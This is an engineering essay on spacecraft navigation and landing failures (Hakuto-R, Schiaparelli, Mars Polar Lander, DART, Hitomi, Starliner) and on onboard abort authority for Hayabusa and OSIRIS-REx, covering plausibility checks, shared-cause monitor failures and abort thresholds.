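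The crater rim accounts for only about 3 km of the 5 km error. ispace does not explain the rest, but the inertial estimate may have drifted once the altimeter could no longer correct it.

The company ispace had planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but changed the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021. Its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The American company Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because the software followed ispace's requirements.

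ispace calls the software error the "most likely" cause. The evidence is strong, because the lander kept transmitting until it crashed and investigators could compare the altimeter's readings with the height that the software was using.

### Schiaparelli's negative height

ESA sent Schiaparelli to Mars to demonstrate landing technology for a later mission. The lander crashed because its software combined a correct range from the altimeter with a wrong estimate of the lander's tilt. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) traces the crash to the opening of the parachute on 19 October 2016. Toni Tolker-Nielsen, ESA's inspector general, chaired the inquiry.

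Schiaparelli's parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung violently beneath it. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018) find in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* that the swing exceeded the gyroscope's limit of about 187.5 degrees per second on one axis for about a second. The measurement unit flagged that it had reached its limit, a condition known as saturation.

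While the flag was set, the software calculated orientation as if the lander were turning steadily at the limiting rate of 187.5 degrees per second. Schiaparelli was actually swinging back and forth, so most of this rotation never happened. The estimated orientation ended up about 165 degrees wrong, with the lander almost upside down.

The team had believed the flag would last only 15 milliseconds, which would have added less than 3 degrees. Nobody measured its duration when the project accepted the unit or tested saturation afterwards. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag.

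Schiaparelli dropped its front heat shield 40 seconds after the parachute opened, and the radar switched on about 15 seconds later. By then the lander was hanging within about 3 degrees of the vertical. The calculation below uses a range of 3.7 km, the lander's height when it later shut off its thrusters.

- With the actual tilt of about 0°, the height is 3.7 km × cos 0° = 3.7 km.
- With the estimated tilt of 165°, it is 3.7 km × (−0.966) = −3.6 km.

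The software checked the radar against the inertial data, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any mismatch would come from the radar, but they had also reasoned that the lander could not land without it, so they set the software to use the radar after five seconds even if the mismatch remained. This kept a working altimeter in use but left the wrong orientation in the calculation.

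Schiaparelli released its parachute because its estimated height was negative, and therefore below the release limit. The thrusters then fired, set to stop once the lander's energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a threshold. On Mars, a height of −3.6 km gives a potential energy of about −13,000 joules per kilogram, which outweighs the kinetic energy of a fall at 150 metres per second. The software therefore stopped the thrusters after three seconds, the earliest it could. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned firing time as 30 seconds. The lander switched on its surface systems in mid-air and hit the ground about 34 seconds later at roughly 150 metres per second.

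Schiaparelli transmitted limited data during the descent, but enough to establish this chain of events with little doubt. The cause of the violent swing is less certain. The inquiry found that rapid changes in the parachute's open area could explain it on their own, though wind and uneven inflation may have contributed. The project's simulator did not include those changes in area. When JPL ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, the swing exceeded the gyroscope's limit in many of the simulated parachute openings.

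### Mars Polar Lander's stored signal

Mars Polar Lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore registered a touchdown when any one leg gave two consecutive contact readings, taken 10 milliseconds apart.

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the movement could make a sensor signal contact for between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Under the system requirements, the software was not to use the sensors until the radar showed that the lander was close to the ground, a height later set at 40 metres. It did wait until then to stop the engines, but it recorded contact signals from the moment the legs unfolded. The probable sequence on 3 December 1999 was as follows:

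1. A leg unfolds, and its sensor gives two contact readings in a row. The software stores a touchdown for that leg.
2. The leg settles and the sensor returns to normal, but the stored touchdown remains.
3. At 40 metres, the software checks for faulty sensors by looking at their latest readings. This sensor now correctly shows no contact, so it passes.
4. The software finds a stored touchdown from a healthy sensor and stops the engines.

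The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22. One added line of code corrected the error in the software for NASA's planned 2001 lander by clearing the stored value before each new check.

Engineers had several chances to find the error earlier. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals, but engineers did not consider them when they reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later. The rule against using the sensors too early was missing from the software specification, so nobody tested it. In June 1998, the team unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. The team fixed the wiring and pushed on the feet to check the sensors, but did not unfold the legs again.

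A test of the 2001 lander revealed the error. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and let go, but the software later stopped the engines before the simulated landing.

Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so the evidence that software caused its loss is indirect. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) still finds "little doubt" about the probable cause. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, lists six other plausible failures, including a landing site that the lander could not survive.

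The strongest evidence that a false touchdown signal destroyed Mars Polar Lander comes from two tests of the 2001 lander's legs at Martian temperatures. In each test, at least one leg produced a false signal long enough to have stopped the engines. The error would probably have destroyed a working lander, but the tests cannot show whether Mars Polar Lander was still working at 40 metres.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL experts had identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. They had no concerns after the lander's builder, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described the software's design and testing to them. After the loss, the review board's top recommendation for the 2001 lander was to transmit data during descent.

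### Checks on an impossible estimate

A plausibility check compares an estimate with physical limits or other onboard information. The last column of the table combines the inquiries' findings with checks that follow from the failures.

| Lander | Onboard estimate | Actual state | Action | Check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | On the ground | About 40 m up | Stopped the engines | Require a current contact signal; compare it with the radar height |
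| Schiaparelli | Several kilometres below ground | About 3.7 km up | Released the parachute, then stopped the thrusters | Reject a negative height; question an upside-down orientation when the radar detects the ground |
| Hakuto-R Mission 1 | At the surface | About 5 km up | Descended slowly until the fuel ran out | Reconsider the altimeter if its readings stay consistent or no touchdown follows |

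Tolker-Nielsen recommends checking orientation, the sign of the height and vertical acceleration, and comparing the descent against the expected timeline. Tolker-Nielsen also recommends flagging sudden changes, since a lander cannot go from 3.7 km up to below ground in one second. However, Hakuto-R's altimeter reading also changed abruptly, and it was correct because the height of the ground beneath the lander had changed. A check that automatically rejected the altimeter after a sudden change would have repeated ispace's error.

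When two sources disagree, the software needs further evidence to decide which is wrong. On Schiaparelli, the radar echoes were that evidence, because an upside-down lander could not have received echoes from the ground. For Hakuto-R, an elevation map could have shown that the ground was about to drop by 3 km, provided the lander's estimate of its horizontal position was accurate enough.

A lander that detects an error also needs a safe way to continue, because it cannot wait in safe mode. Mars Polar Lander only had to keep its engines running until a leg actually touched the ground. Schiaparelli would have needed a new estimate of its orientation. Tolker-Nielsen suggests that Schiaparelli's four-antenna radar could have supplied the tilt in two directions. The inquiry believed that a soft landing might still have been possible, but no flight has tested that recovery.

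The inquiry recommended that the next ExoMars lander have software that could handle saturation, for example by ignoring the inertial measurements while the parachute opened. It also recommended making full use of that lander's two inertial units so that it could survive losing track of its orientation. These measures address a wider range of faults than shortening the saturation flag, which would have fixed only the one that occurred.

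### Late readings on Hakuto-R Mission 2

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025, Japanese time. Its software had not rejected good altimeter data. ispace (2025) found that the laser rangefinder began to provide valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports that the first measurement came less than half a mile, or about 800 metres, above the ground.

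Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the lander was 193 metres above the surface and descending at 42 metres per second when its telemetry ended. At that speed, it would have reached the surface in less than five seconds. To stop in the remaining distance, its engines would have needed a thrust of nearly four times its lunar weight.

A plausibility check could have detected the missing readings but not replaced them. The lander would still have needed another way to measure its height, or a rule for aborting the descent while it had enough height and fuel to do so.

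ispace ruled out the guidance software, the propulsion and the power supply. It also found no sign that engineers had mounted the rangefinder at the wrong angle or that the lander had tilted abnormally. By elimination, it concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. The underlying cause remained open. *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says* reports four possibilities, one of which is that the lunar surface reflected the laser in an unexpected way.

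ispace officials stressed that the software fixes from the company's first mission had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025). Mission 2 was a limited test of those fixes, because the software had few valid laser readings to accept or reject.

ispace announced that it would reselect its landing sensors and expand testing, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million) across its next two missions. An outside task force then looked beyond the rangefinder itself. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists seven recommendations, including better selection of suppliers, more resources for testing and better handling of faults on board. In response, ispace is combining testing and flight operations in one unit and setting up a committee to assess technical risks independently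 of management strategy.

The task force also recommended terrain-relative navigation, the method Perseverance used to locate itself during its landing by comparing pictures of the ground with a map. ispace plans to install a system already in development and to draw on the Japanese space agency's experience with its SLIM lander. Such a system could help a lander account for a crater rim like the one on Mission 1, but the lander would still need a reliable rangefinder close to the ground, where Mission 2 failed.

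NASA is also developing navigation for precise landings. Its *Practicing for Safe Landings on the Moon and Beyond* (2026) shows a drone performing flight manoeuvres in August 2026 while carrying a system named Safe and Precise Landing – Integrated Capabilities.

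## Spacecraft in orbit that misjudged their position, rotation or time

A spacecraft in orbit usually has more time than a lander to correct a wrong state estimate, but three spacecraft still failed to do so in time. In 2005, NASA's DART collided with the satellite it was approaching. In 2016, Japan's Hitomi observatory spun until it broke apart. In 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule missed the burn it needed to reach the International Space Station. In each case, another measurement could have exposed the error.

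### DART's repeated resets

The spacecraft DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) launched on 15 April 2005 to approach MUBLCOM, a military communications satellite that had finished its mission, without help from the ground. DART was unrelated to the later NASA probe of the same name that hit an asteroid. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that DART could not receive any commands, because its designers thought this suited a test of autonomy.

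DART first navigated with GPS receivers on both spacecraft. For the last few hundred metres, it used a sensor that bounced laser light off targets on MUBLCOM. This sensor gave only MUBLCOM's direction between 500 and 200 metres away, but could also measure its distance closer in.

The software continually predicted DART's position and speed and compared them with the GPS readings. When the two differed too much, it discarded its own estimate and started again from the GPS readings. This rule was the opposite of the one on the first Hakuto-R lander. It would have worked if the readings had been accurate, but the velocity from DART's main receiver was always wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. An uncorrected error of that size shifts the calculated position by 108 metres in three minutes. The estimate drifted away from the readings until the software reset it, again with a wrong velocity.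 This happened about every three minutes throughout the mission.

The navigation filter should have corrected the velocity between resets, but shortly before launch engineers had lowered its gain, the setting that determines how far each measurement moves the estimate. They made the change after finding a unit-conversion error in a simulation, and skipped a test with the flight hardware and software because of schedule pressure. The investigation board found that the original gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

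The velocity error was a known bug, but the DART team had never installed the fix. Most of the team thought the navigation software did not use the receiver's velocity, and did not know that a poorly documented change had made the reset use it. Ground tests could not reveal the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

As the estimate jumped about, DART fired its thrusters to correct course errors that did not exist. Ground controllers saw that it was using far too much fuel but could not intervene.

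DART would start measuring distance with the laser sensor only after passing through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, located 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor continued to supply only the direction to MUBLCOM, with increasing accuracy. DART steered straight at MUBLCOM without a correct measurement of the distance.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
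| About 8 hours after launch | DART completes the rendezvous phase and begins its close approach |
| 83 seconds before impact | Collision avoidance activates |
| Impact, less than 11 hours after launch | DART hits MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second |
| 3 minutes 49 seconds after impact | The software calculates that fuel is nearly exhausted and starts DART's departure |

At the moment of impact, DART's software calculated that MUBLCOM was 130 metres away and that DART was backing off at 0.3 metres per second. The collision avoidance system used the same figures. When it activated, the two spacecraft were about 125 metres apart, assuming DART was already closing at a steady 1.5 metres per second. But without a correct distance or speed, the system could not work out an effective manoeuvre.

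DART still had about 30% of its fuel when it ended the mission. Its software had overestimated how much it was using. According to NASA, the remaining fuel would have lasted some minutes more, too little to complete the mission even without the collision. MUBLCOM survived and returned to operation in a slightly higher orbit. DART met none of its 14 requirements for close-range flight.

The board's chairman, Scott Croomes, told reporters that "there was not one single cause" and that the failure would not have happened if any one of the contributing errors had been absent, SpaceNews reports. One of these errors was in the team's fault analysis, which considered what would happen if a navigation sensor stopped working but not if it gave slightly wrong readings. The board recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation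 sensors. DART carried a sensor that could have measured the distance, but errors in its navigation kept that function from switching on.

### Hitomi's false rotation

Hitomi was an X-ray observatory that the Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched in February 2016. It measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which register a little rotation even when a spacecraft is still, an error called the bias. The software estimated the bias by comparing the gyroscopes with a star tracker, a camera that determines the spacecraft's orientation from the positions of stars. It could then subtract the bias from the gyroscope readings when the star tracker had no view of the stars.

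JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs what happened after Hitomi turned towards a new target early on 26 March. After each turn, the software restarted its navigation filter with a high gain so that it would settle quickly and leave more time for observing. This briefly made the bias estimate much too large, until further star tracker readings brought it down. The same thing had happened after earlier turns without causing trouble.

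This time, the star tracker supplied data just long enough to raise the estimated gyroscope bias, then lost its lock on the stars, probably because too few bright ones were in view. The estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software subtracted this from the gyroscope readings and calculated that the satellite was rotating, although it was almost still. The reaction wheels then acted to cancel the supposed rotation and set the satellite rotating at about 21.7 degrees per hour.

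| Time in Japan, 26 March 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:22 | The turn is due to end, with Hitomi out of contact |
| About 04:10 | The star tracker briefly supplies data; the bias estimate jumps and sticks |
| About 04:14 | The star tracker recovers, but the software rejects its readings |
| 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52 | Stations in Spain and Australia receive telemetry showing an abnormal orientation |
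| 10:06–10:10 | The reaction wheels reach their limit and Hitomi changes to thruster control |
| About 10:37 | Hitomi breaks apart |

The star tracker was working again within about four minutes. But the software ignored any star tracker reading that differed from its own calculation by more than 1 degree, an acceptance test like the one that rejected Hakuto-R's altimeter readings. At 21.7 degrees per hour, a difference of 1 degree builds up in less than three minutes. The designers added this test because the tracker sometimes gave noisy readings and the gyroscopes were fairly accurate without the tracker. They expected ground controllers to deal with a difference that lasted longer.

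The reaction wheels stored the momentum that built up. Electromagnets normally remove it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but controlling them requires an accurate estimate of which way the satellite is facing. Because the orientation estimate was wrong, the electromagnets failed to remove the momentum, and by the 09:52 contact the wheels held 112 of the 120 newton-metre-seconds that the design allowed.

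When the wheels passed the limit, Hitomi went into a safe hold in which thrusters were meant to stop any rotation and turn the solar panels towards the Sun. Four weeks earlier, controllers had sent up new thruster settings because extending the satellite's instrument boom had changed its balance. One software tool calculated the settings, and an operator at a support company had to type them into a second tool, changing negative numbers to positive. The operator had not done this task before, had no manual for it, and left the minus signs in. A colleague was supposed to check the settings on a simulator, but the spoken request did not make this clear. JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had done the check.

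With these settings, an attempt to slow the rotation could fire thrusters that increased it. JAXA calculates that spinning about the axis on which Hitomi was turning would break the boom at 125 degrees per second and the solar panels at 150. The original false rotation was 0.006 degrees per second, so the safe hold must have made Hitomi spin at least 20,000 times faster. JAXA could not retrieve the onboard recordings, and its account of this last half-hour relies on simulations. The telemetry does confirm the stuck bias and the rejected star tracker readings.

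Hitomi also had Sun sensors, but its automatic check on the Sun's direction used the orientation calculated by the attitude software, which was wrong. The designers chose this because Hitomi could normally point its panels up to 30 degrees away from the Sun, while the sensors were accurate only up to 20 degrees. Using the sensors might have caused unnecessary safe holds and reduced observing time. The designers had also considered having the spacecraft react when the Sun left the sensors' wider field of view, at 41 degrees, or when star tracker data stopped updating the orientation estimate. They left both cases to ground controllers, who did not receive clear enough instructions.

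The satellite had a second star tracker, but controllers had not finished adjusting the pair and were using only one. The planned setting for both would not have helped, because the software would have ignored both trackers and relied on the gyroscopes if either tracker became unavailable. It was set up this way because switching between trackers could disturb the satellite's pointing for several minutes.

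By the 05:49 contact, Hitomi had turned by about 36 degrees and its solar power had fallen. The Spanish station received telemetry showing this more than four hours before the safe hold, but JAXA was using its overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the telemetry. Controllers had been using this procedure since 17 March, although the star trackers had lost lock several times since launch and the cause was still unresolved.

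### Starliner's wrong clock

Starliner launched without a crew on 20 December 2019 for its first flight to the space station. As planned, the Atlas V rocket released it on a suborbital path. Starliner was then to reach orbit with a 40-second engine burn 31 minutes after liftoff, but its software timed the burn from a mission clock that was wrong by 11 hours.

The rocket sets the correct time for liftoff during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. The capsule was supposed to get the time from the rocket once the terminal count had begun. NASASpaceflight (2020) reports that the software read the rocket's clock before then and did not read it again.

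| Time after liftoff | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 minutes | The planned burn does not happen; small thrusters fire to hold the capsule's orientation |
| About 39 minutes | A backup opportunity for the burn passes while controllers try to send commands |
| Later the same day | Controllers get a command through, and a long thruster burn puts Starliner in a stable orbit |
| Two days | Starliner lands in New Mexico without having visited the station |

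NASASpaceflight (2019) reports that the software treated the burn as under way, whereas Aviation Week's *Boeing Starliner Lands After Abbreviated Flight Test* reports that it treated the burn as complete. In either case, the small thrusters kept firing to hold a precise orientation that Starliner did not need. By the time it reached a stable orbit, the capsule had used 25% more propellant than planned. It had enough left to land but not to reach the station.

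Controllers soon saw that the burn had not happened, but had trouble reaching the capsule. On launch day, NASA's administrator blamed a gap between the relay satellites that carry commands. GeekWire reports that Boeing blamed the capsule's orientation a day later, and then radio noise from the Earth at frequencies close to those of mobile phone towers. NASA and Boeing's joint review attributed the trouble to radio interference. A gap between satellites would have been bad luck, and the capsule's orientation would have been a side effect of the clock error, but interference was a separate fault that blocked controllers' attempts to correct the first.

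The software could have caught the error by reading the rocket's clock again during the terminal count. It could also have checked its own clock against Starliner's separation from the rocket. That happened less than half an hour after liftoff, so an 11-hour error was detectable at that point. An accelerometer could have shown that the main burn was not happening. NASA and Boeing mention no such check in their accounts.

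Boeing had tested the flight in separate parts. One test ran from the countdown until just after separation from the rocket, ending before the wrong time could have any effect. Another ran from that point through the burn but did not use the time from the rocket. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, told Aerospace America that continuing the first test through the burn would have revealed the error. For later flights, Boeing planned a single test from launch to docking.

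After the missed burn, engineers reviewed the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit and found that it had the wrong map of the thrusters on the service module, the section that the capsule discards before re-entry. After separation, the module might have fired the wrong thrusters and hit the capsule. The correct test hardware had gone to New Mexico for an engine test, so Boeing had tested this code on an emulator from other Boeing programmes. That emulator did not have Starliner's thruster map. When engineers repeated the test on the right hardware, the error appeared, and controllers sent up a correction before the landing. A simulator test could also have revealed Hitomi's wrong thruster settings, but nobody ran one during the four weeks they were on board.

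### Shared causes between a controller and its monitor

A simple calculation shows why DART's collision avoidance added so little protection. If a spacecraft's navigation fails dangerously on one flight in 1,000, and an independent monitor misses 1% of these failures, both fail on only one flight in 100,000.

Now suppose that 10% of the navigation failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a bad reading that both use. The chance that both fail on a given flight becomes:

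0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

Both then fail on about one flight in 9,200, roughly eleven times as often as before. Improving the monitor barely helps, because even if it caught all the failures without a shared cause, both would still fail on one flight in 10,000. Engineers gain more by removing the shared cause. On DART, almost any serious error in the position estimate was a shared cause, so for the failure that mattered most, the proportion of cases with a shared cause was close to 100% rather than 10%.

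A separate sensor removes only one kind of dependence. DART's laser sensor did not depend on GPS, but its distance measurement was set to switch on only after DART reached the right place. Hitomi's safe hold switched to backup gyroscopes, Sun sensors, thrusters and computer, which would have helped if an original had broken, but the backup thrusters fired according to the same wrong settings.

Hitomi's bad thruster settings also make it less certain that a Sun sensor would have saved it. Checking the Sun's direction could have raised the alarm hours earlier, but if the satellite had responded with its thruster safe hold, it would probably have broken up earlier too. In the recovery JAXA describes, the alarm instead triggers a safe hold that uses the reaction wheels. The satellite switches to its backup computer, which clears the false bias, and the electromagnets can then remove the stored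 momentum without the thrusters. The bad settings would have remained, however, and the next fault to require thrusters could still have destroyed the satellite.

Assumptions are harder to separate than equipment, because the same people often design the controller, the monitor and the tests. DART's designers assumed that navigation errors would be small, and this assumption shaped both the size of the sphere and the collision avoidance system. On Earth Observing-1, engineers generated many of the executive's checks from the planner's model, so those checks shared the planner's assumptions. In response to DART, NASA recommended that engineers check simulations as rigorously as flight software. This would have helped with the simulated GPS receiver, but not with a condition that nobody had thought to include.

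Ground controllers are often the most independent monitor a spacecraft has, since they can compare telemetry with what they expected and question the assumptions behind both. They had access to useful evidence in all three cases, but DART could not receive commands, interference delayed their commands to Starliner, and nobody was looking at the data from Hitomi.

### The price of another alarm

Every extra monitor can also be wrong. The Hitomi team was reasonably concerned about its Sun sensors, because a strict limit at 20 degrees would have interrupted healthy observations. But the 41-degree check was outside the satellite's normal pointing range. Even if Hitomi had started 30 degrees to one side of the Sun and rotated across it, it would have reached 41 degrees on the other side in about three and a quarter hours, well before the wheels reached their limit.

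Such a slow error leaves time to filter out false alarms. Before interrupting an observation, the software could have required the Sun to be missing for many minutes and checked whether the solar panels had also lost power. It would still have needed to account for the Earth's shadow, which can hide the Sun on each 96-minute orbit. Predicting when the satellite will be in shadow requires its position in orbit but not its orientation, so Hitomi's orientation error would not have affected the prediction.

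DART could not have waited so long, because its collision avoidance activated only 83 seconds before impact. A monitor on DART would have to act on less evidence and would probably give more false alarms. If a false alarm made DART back away from MUBLCOM, the approach would fail, but both spacecraft would stay intact. False alarms are much harder to accept during Starliner's burn into orbit, when shutting down healthy thrusters could leave the capsule on a path back to Earth.

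Starliner may have produced a false alarm of this kind. Its recovery burn used the thrusters for far longer than planned, and some gave readings that suggested overheating. Boeing called these "false positives". Once the capsule was in a stable orbit, the thrusters were turned off for a time as a precaution. All but one later returned to service.

More recent findings cast doubt on that explanation. *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter from NASA's administrator to its staff, reports that controllers declared ten thrusters failed on the 2019 flight. In June 2024, several thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station with two astronauts on board, and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes Isaacman's criticism that investigations of the earlier flights often stopped at the immediate cause and sometimes got even that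 wrong. These findings do not prove that the overheating in 2019 was real, but they show the risk of dismissing an alarm as false before establishing its cause.

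## Authority to abort or divert in landing, sampling and docking

A probe approaching an asteroid, or a cargo ship approaching a space station, can usually back away from a suspected danger and try again. A robotic lander close to the ground rarely has that option, so its authority is mostly to choose where it lands.

An abort is an onboard decision to break off a manoeuvre and go to a preset safer course. People have to settle four things before the manoeuvre begins:

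- the trigger, which is the measurement or prediction that starts the abort;
- the last moment to decide, after which the spacecraft can no longer avoid contact;
- the retreat path, which has to be safe from wherever the abort may start;
- who may order another attempt.

The last moment depends on how fast the spacecraft is closing and how hard it can brake. The distance it needs is:

distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

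Here v is the closing speed, t is the time the software takes to detect the danger and start the thrusters, and a is the braking acceleration. With illustrative values of 10 seconds for t and 0.01 metres per second squared for a, a probe closing at 0.1 metres per second needs 1.5 metres to stop. At 1 metre per second it needs 60 metres, 40 times as far. Slow approaches therefore let the software wait for better measurements before it commits.

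### When an abort is worth its cost

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that continuing will end in a collision. Let C be the loss from a collision and A the cost of a safe abort, mainly fuel and time. The retreat can also go wrong, with probability r, and destroy the spacecraft. The expected loss from continuing is p × C, and from aborting it is A + r × C. Aborting is better when:

p > A ÷ C + r

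Suppose, for illustration, that a collision means a loss of 1,000 units, a safe abort means a loss of 10, and one abort in 500 destroys the spacecraft. The threshold for aborting is then a collision risk of 0.01 + 0.002, or 1.2%. If the estimated risk is 3%, the expected loss is 30 units from continuing and 12 from aborting, so the spacecraft should abort, even though 97% of such aborts will be unnecessary. If the risk is 0.5%, the expected loss from continuing is only 5 units, so the spacecraft should continue.

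The table applies four thresholds to 1,000 hypothetical approaches. The risk is 0.1% in 900 of them, 1% in 60, 5% in 30 and 40% in 10. An abort is false if continuing would have been harmless. The figures are averages, and the losses include failed retreats.

| Abort if the risk exceeds | Aborts | False aborts | Spacecraft lost | Total loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 3.0 | 3,120 |
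| 1.2% | 40 | 34.5 | 1.6 | 1,980 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 93.9 | 1.1 | 2,100 |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 993 | 2.0 | 12,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.2% to 0.5% saves about half a spacecraft per 1,000 approaches but causes 60 more aborts. Lowering it further loses more spacecraft than it saves, because every abort carries a small risk.

The right threshold can also change during a mission. If an abort would use up the last chance to collect a sample worth 300 units, A rises to at least 300 and the threshold rises to about 30%. If a collision could kill a space station's crew, C is far larger, and the threshold falls until most of what remains of the threshold comes from the risk of the retreat.

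None of this helps if p is badly wrong. DART's collision avoidance system had a trigger and a retreat maneuver, but it calculated the danger from an incorrect position estimate.

### Hayabusa's blocked retreat from Itokawa

The Japanese probe Hayabusa reached the asteroid Itokawa in 2005 with a sampling horn that was supposed to touch the surface for about a second. The probe's solar panels stuck out on both sides and might hit a rock first, so the Fan Beam Sensor scanned the space beneath them. If the sensor detected an obstacle, the probe would fire four thrusters under its body and abandon the descent, according to a description that Lakdawalla (2005) quotes.

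JAXA kept control over when Hayabusa attempted its descents. JAXA's *Hayabusa’s Practice Descent (Rehearsal) on November 4th* (2005) reports that the practice descent on 4 November went as planned down to about 700 metres before the navigation computer detected an anomaly. The team found the cause and took the probe to within 70 metres of the surface on 9 November. The next day, JAXA's *Hayabusa approached within 70 meters of Itokawa* (2005) gave dates for another rehearsal and two sampling attempts.

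On its first sampling attempt, Hayabusa landed on Itokawa but collected no sample. JAXA's *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005) reconstructs the morning of 20 November from data the probe recorded.

| Japanese time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:33 | Controllers order the final vertical descent |
| 05:30 | Hayabusa slows itself at 40 m and leaves a target marker to fall ahead of it |
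| 05:40 | At 17 m it begins to fall freely, aligns itself with the slope and stops sending telemetry, as planned |
| After 05:40 | The obstacle sensor detects reflected light and triggers an abort |
| About 06:10 | Hayabusa touches the surface and bounces |
| About 06:30 | After a second bounce it settles on Itokawa |
| 06:58 | Controllers order an emergency take-off |

Hayabusa came down despite the abort because a second rule in its software allowed an emergency ascent only if the probe's orientation was within a set margin. The limit is sensible because thrusters under a tilted spacecraft push it sideways as well as up. Hayabusa had just tilted to match the ground and was outside the margin, so the software continued a safe descent instead.

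Hayabusa then landed even though its software had triggered an abort. Because of the abort, the software did not activate the touchdown sensor, and without a touchdown signal it did not fire the bullet meant to throw up material for the sample. The probe stayed in contact with the ground for about half an hour while its thrusters kept firing in 15-millisecond bursts, too weak to lift it off.

Controllers did not know where Hayabusa was. It landed while tracking was passing from NASA's antennas to Japan's Usuda station, so nobody saw the change in speed that would have revealed the landing. On 21 November, JAXA still believed that the probe had not landed. The order to take off was right because the probe was on the surface, but the people who gave the order did not yet know that. The probe went into safe mode after leaving, and recovery took two days.

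For the next attempt, on 26 November, the team changed the abort rule. Matogawa (2005), in *The Longest Day of “HAYABUSA*, an account by a JAXA executive written the following day, explains that the obstacle sensor had already stopped earlier rehearsals even at its lowest detection range. The team disconnected it from the abort and kept three triggers:

- the laser altimeter loses sight of Itokawa;
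- two of the four beams that measure the slope stop working;
- the probe tilts more than 60 degrees relative to the ground.

The sensor detected an obstacle again, but this time the descent continued. Hayabusa touched the surface at about 10 centimetres per second and rose again. One harmless landing does not prove that the earlier alarms were false. The team still had reason to accept the risk, because Hayabusa had lost two reaction wheels, each abort used time and fuel, and repeated aborts would have ended the mission without a sample, just as a crash would have.

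The triumph Matogawa describes was premature, because later data indicated that the bullets had probably not fired. Even so, the capsule that returned to Earth in 2010 held tiny grains from Itokawa.

### Hayabusa2's aborted descents

JAXA's next asteroid probe, Hayabusa2, was able to abort descents and retreat successfully. During a rehearsal in September 2018, it turned back about 600 metres above the asteroid Ryugu because its laser altimeter could no longer measure the distance to the unusually dark surface. In May 2019, while descending to drop a marker, it turned back at about 50 metres because of faulty altimeter readings.

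In both cases, Hayabusa2 aborted an operation that the team could repeat. Controllers approved the descent and its abort limits in advance, and the probe could end the descent but could not start another. After each abort, they investigated the readings, adjusted the plan and sent the probe down again. Hayabusa2 collected material in February and July 2019, so the aborts delayed sampling but did not prevent it.

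### A map of where not to touch Bennu

NASA's OSIRIS-REx took its sample from the asteroid Bennu on 20 October 2020. Its engineers had originally planned no abort of this kind, but they had to add one because of conditions at the asteroid. Burns, who managed the project, and Lauretta, who led the science, describe the change in *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (2025).

Measurements from Earth had suggested that Bennu had broad areas of fine gravel, so engineers designed the probe to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. The surface turned out to be covered in boulders, and the largest hazard-free areas were only 4 metres in radius. Every candidate site had large boulders at or near its edge. The probe might also tip by as much as 25 degrees on contact and strike a boulder as it backed away.

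The team made two changes to the flight plan. The laser altimeter gave erratic readings over such rough ground, so they replaced it with Natural Feature Tracking, software they had added late in development as an alternative. This is a form of terrain-relative navigation, which Perseverance later used on Mars. *Autonomous navigation performance using natural feature tracking* describes how the software uses a terrain model to draw each catalogued feature as it should look, searches for it in the latest picture, and uses the matches to estimate the probe's position and velocity.

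The other change was a software patch that gave OSIRIS-REx the authority to abort an attempt. For each site, people on the ground made a hazard map showing where a touch could cause damage. They set the limit at a 0.5% probability of damage as the spacecraft backed away. They marked some spots with a known hazard as acceptable because the risk there was below the limit.

OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020) gives the timing of the probe's descent to Bennu. Eleven minutes before contact, the probe began a burn to match the asteroid's rotation. Nine minutes before contact, it calculated its position and speed to predict where it would touch down. At 5 metres, its last chance to abort, the probe would fire its thrusters and leave if the predicted point was in a prohibited area.

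The probe was descending at 10 centimetres per second, so at 5 metres above Bennu it had about 50 seconds to stop. A signal took more than 15 minutes to reach Earth, so the probe would have touched the surface long before controllers received the result of the check.

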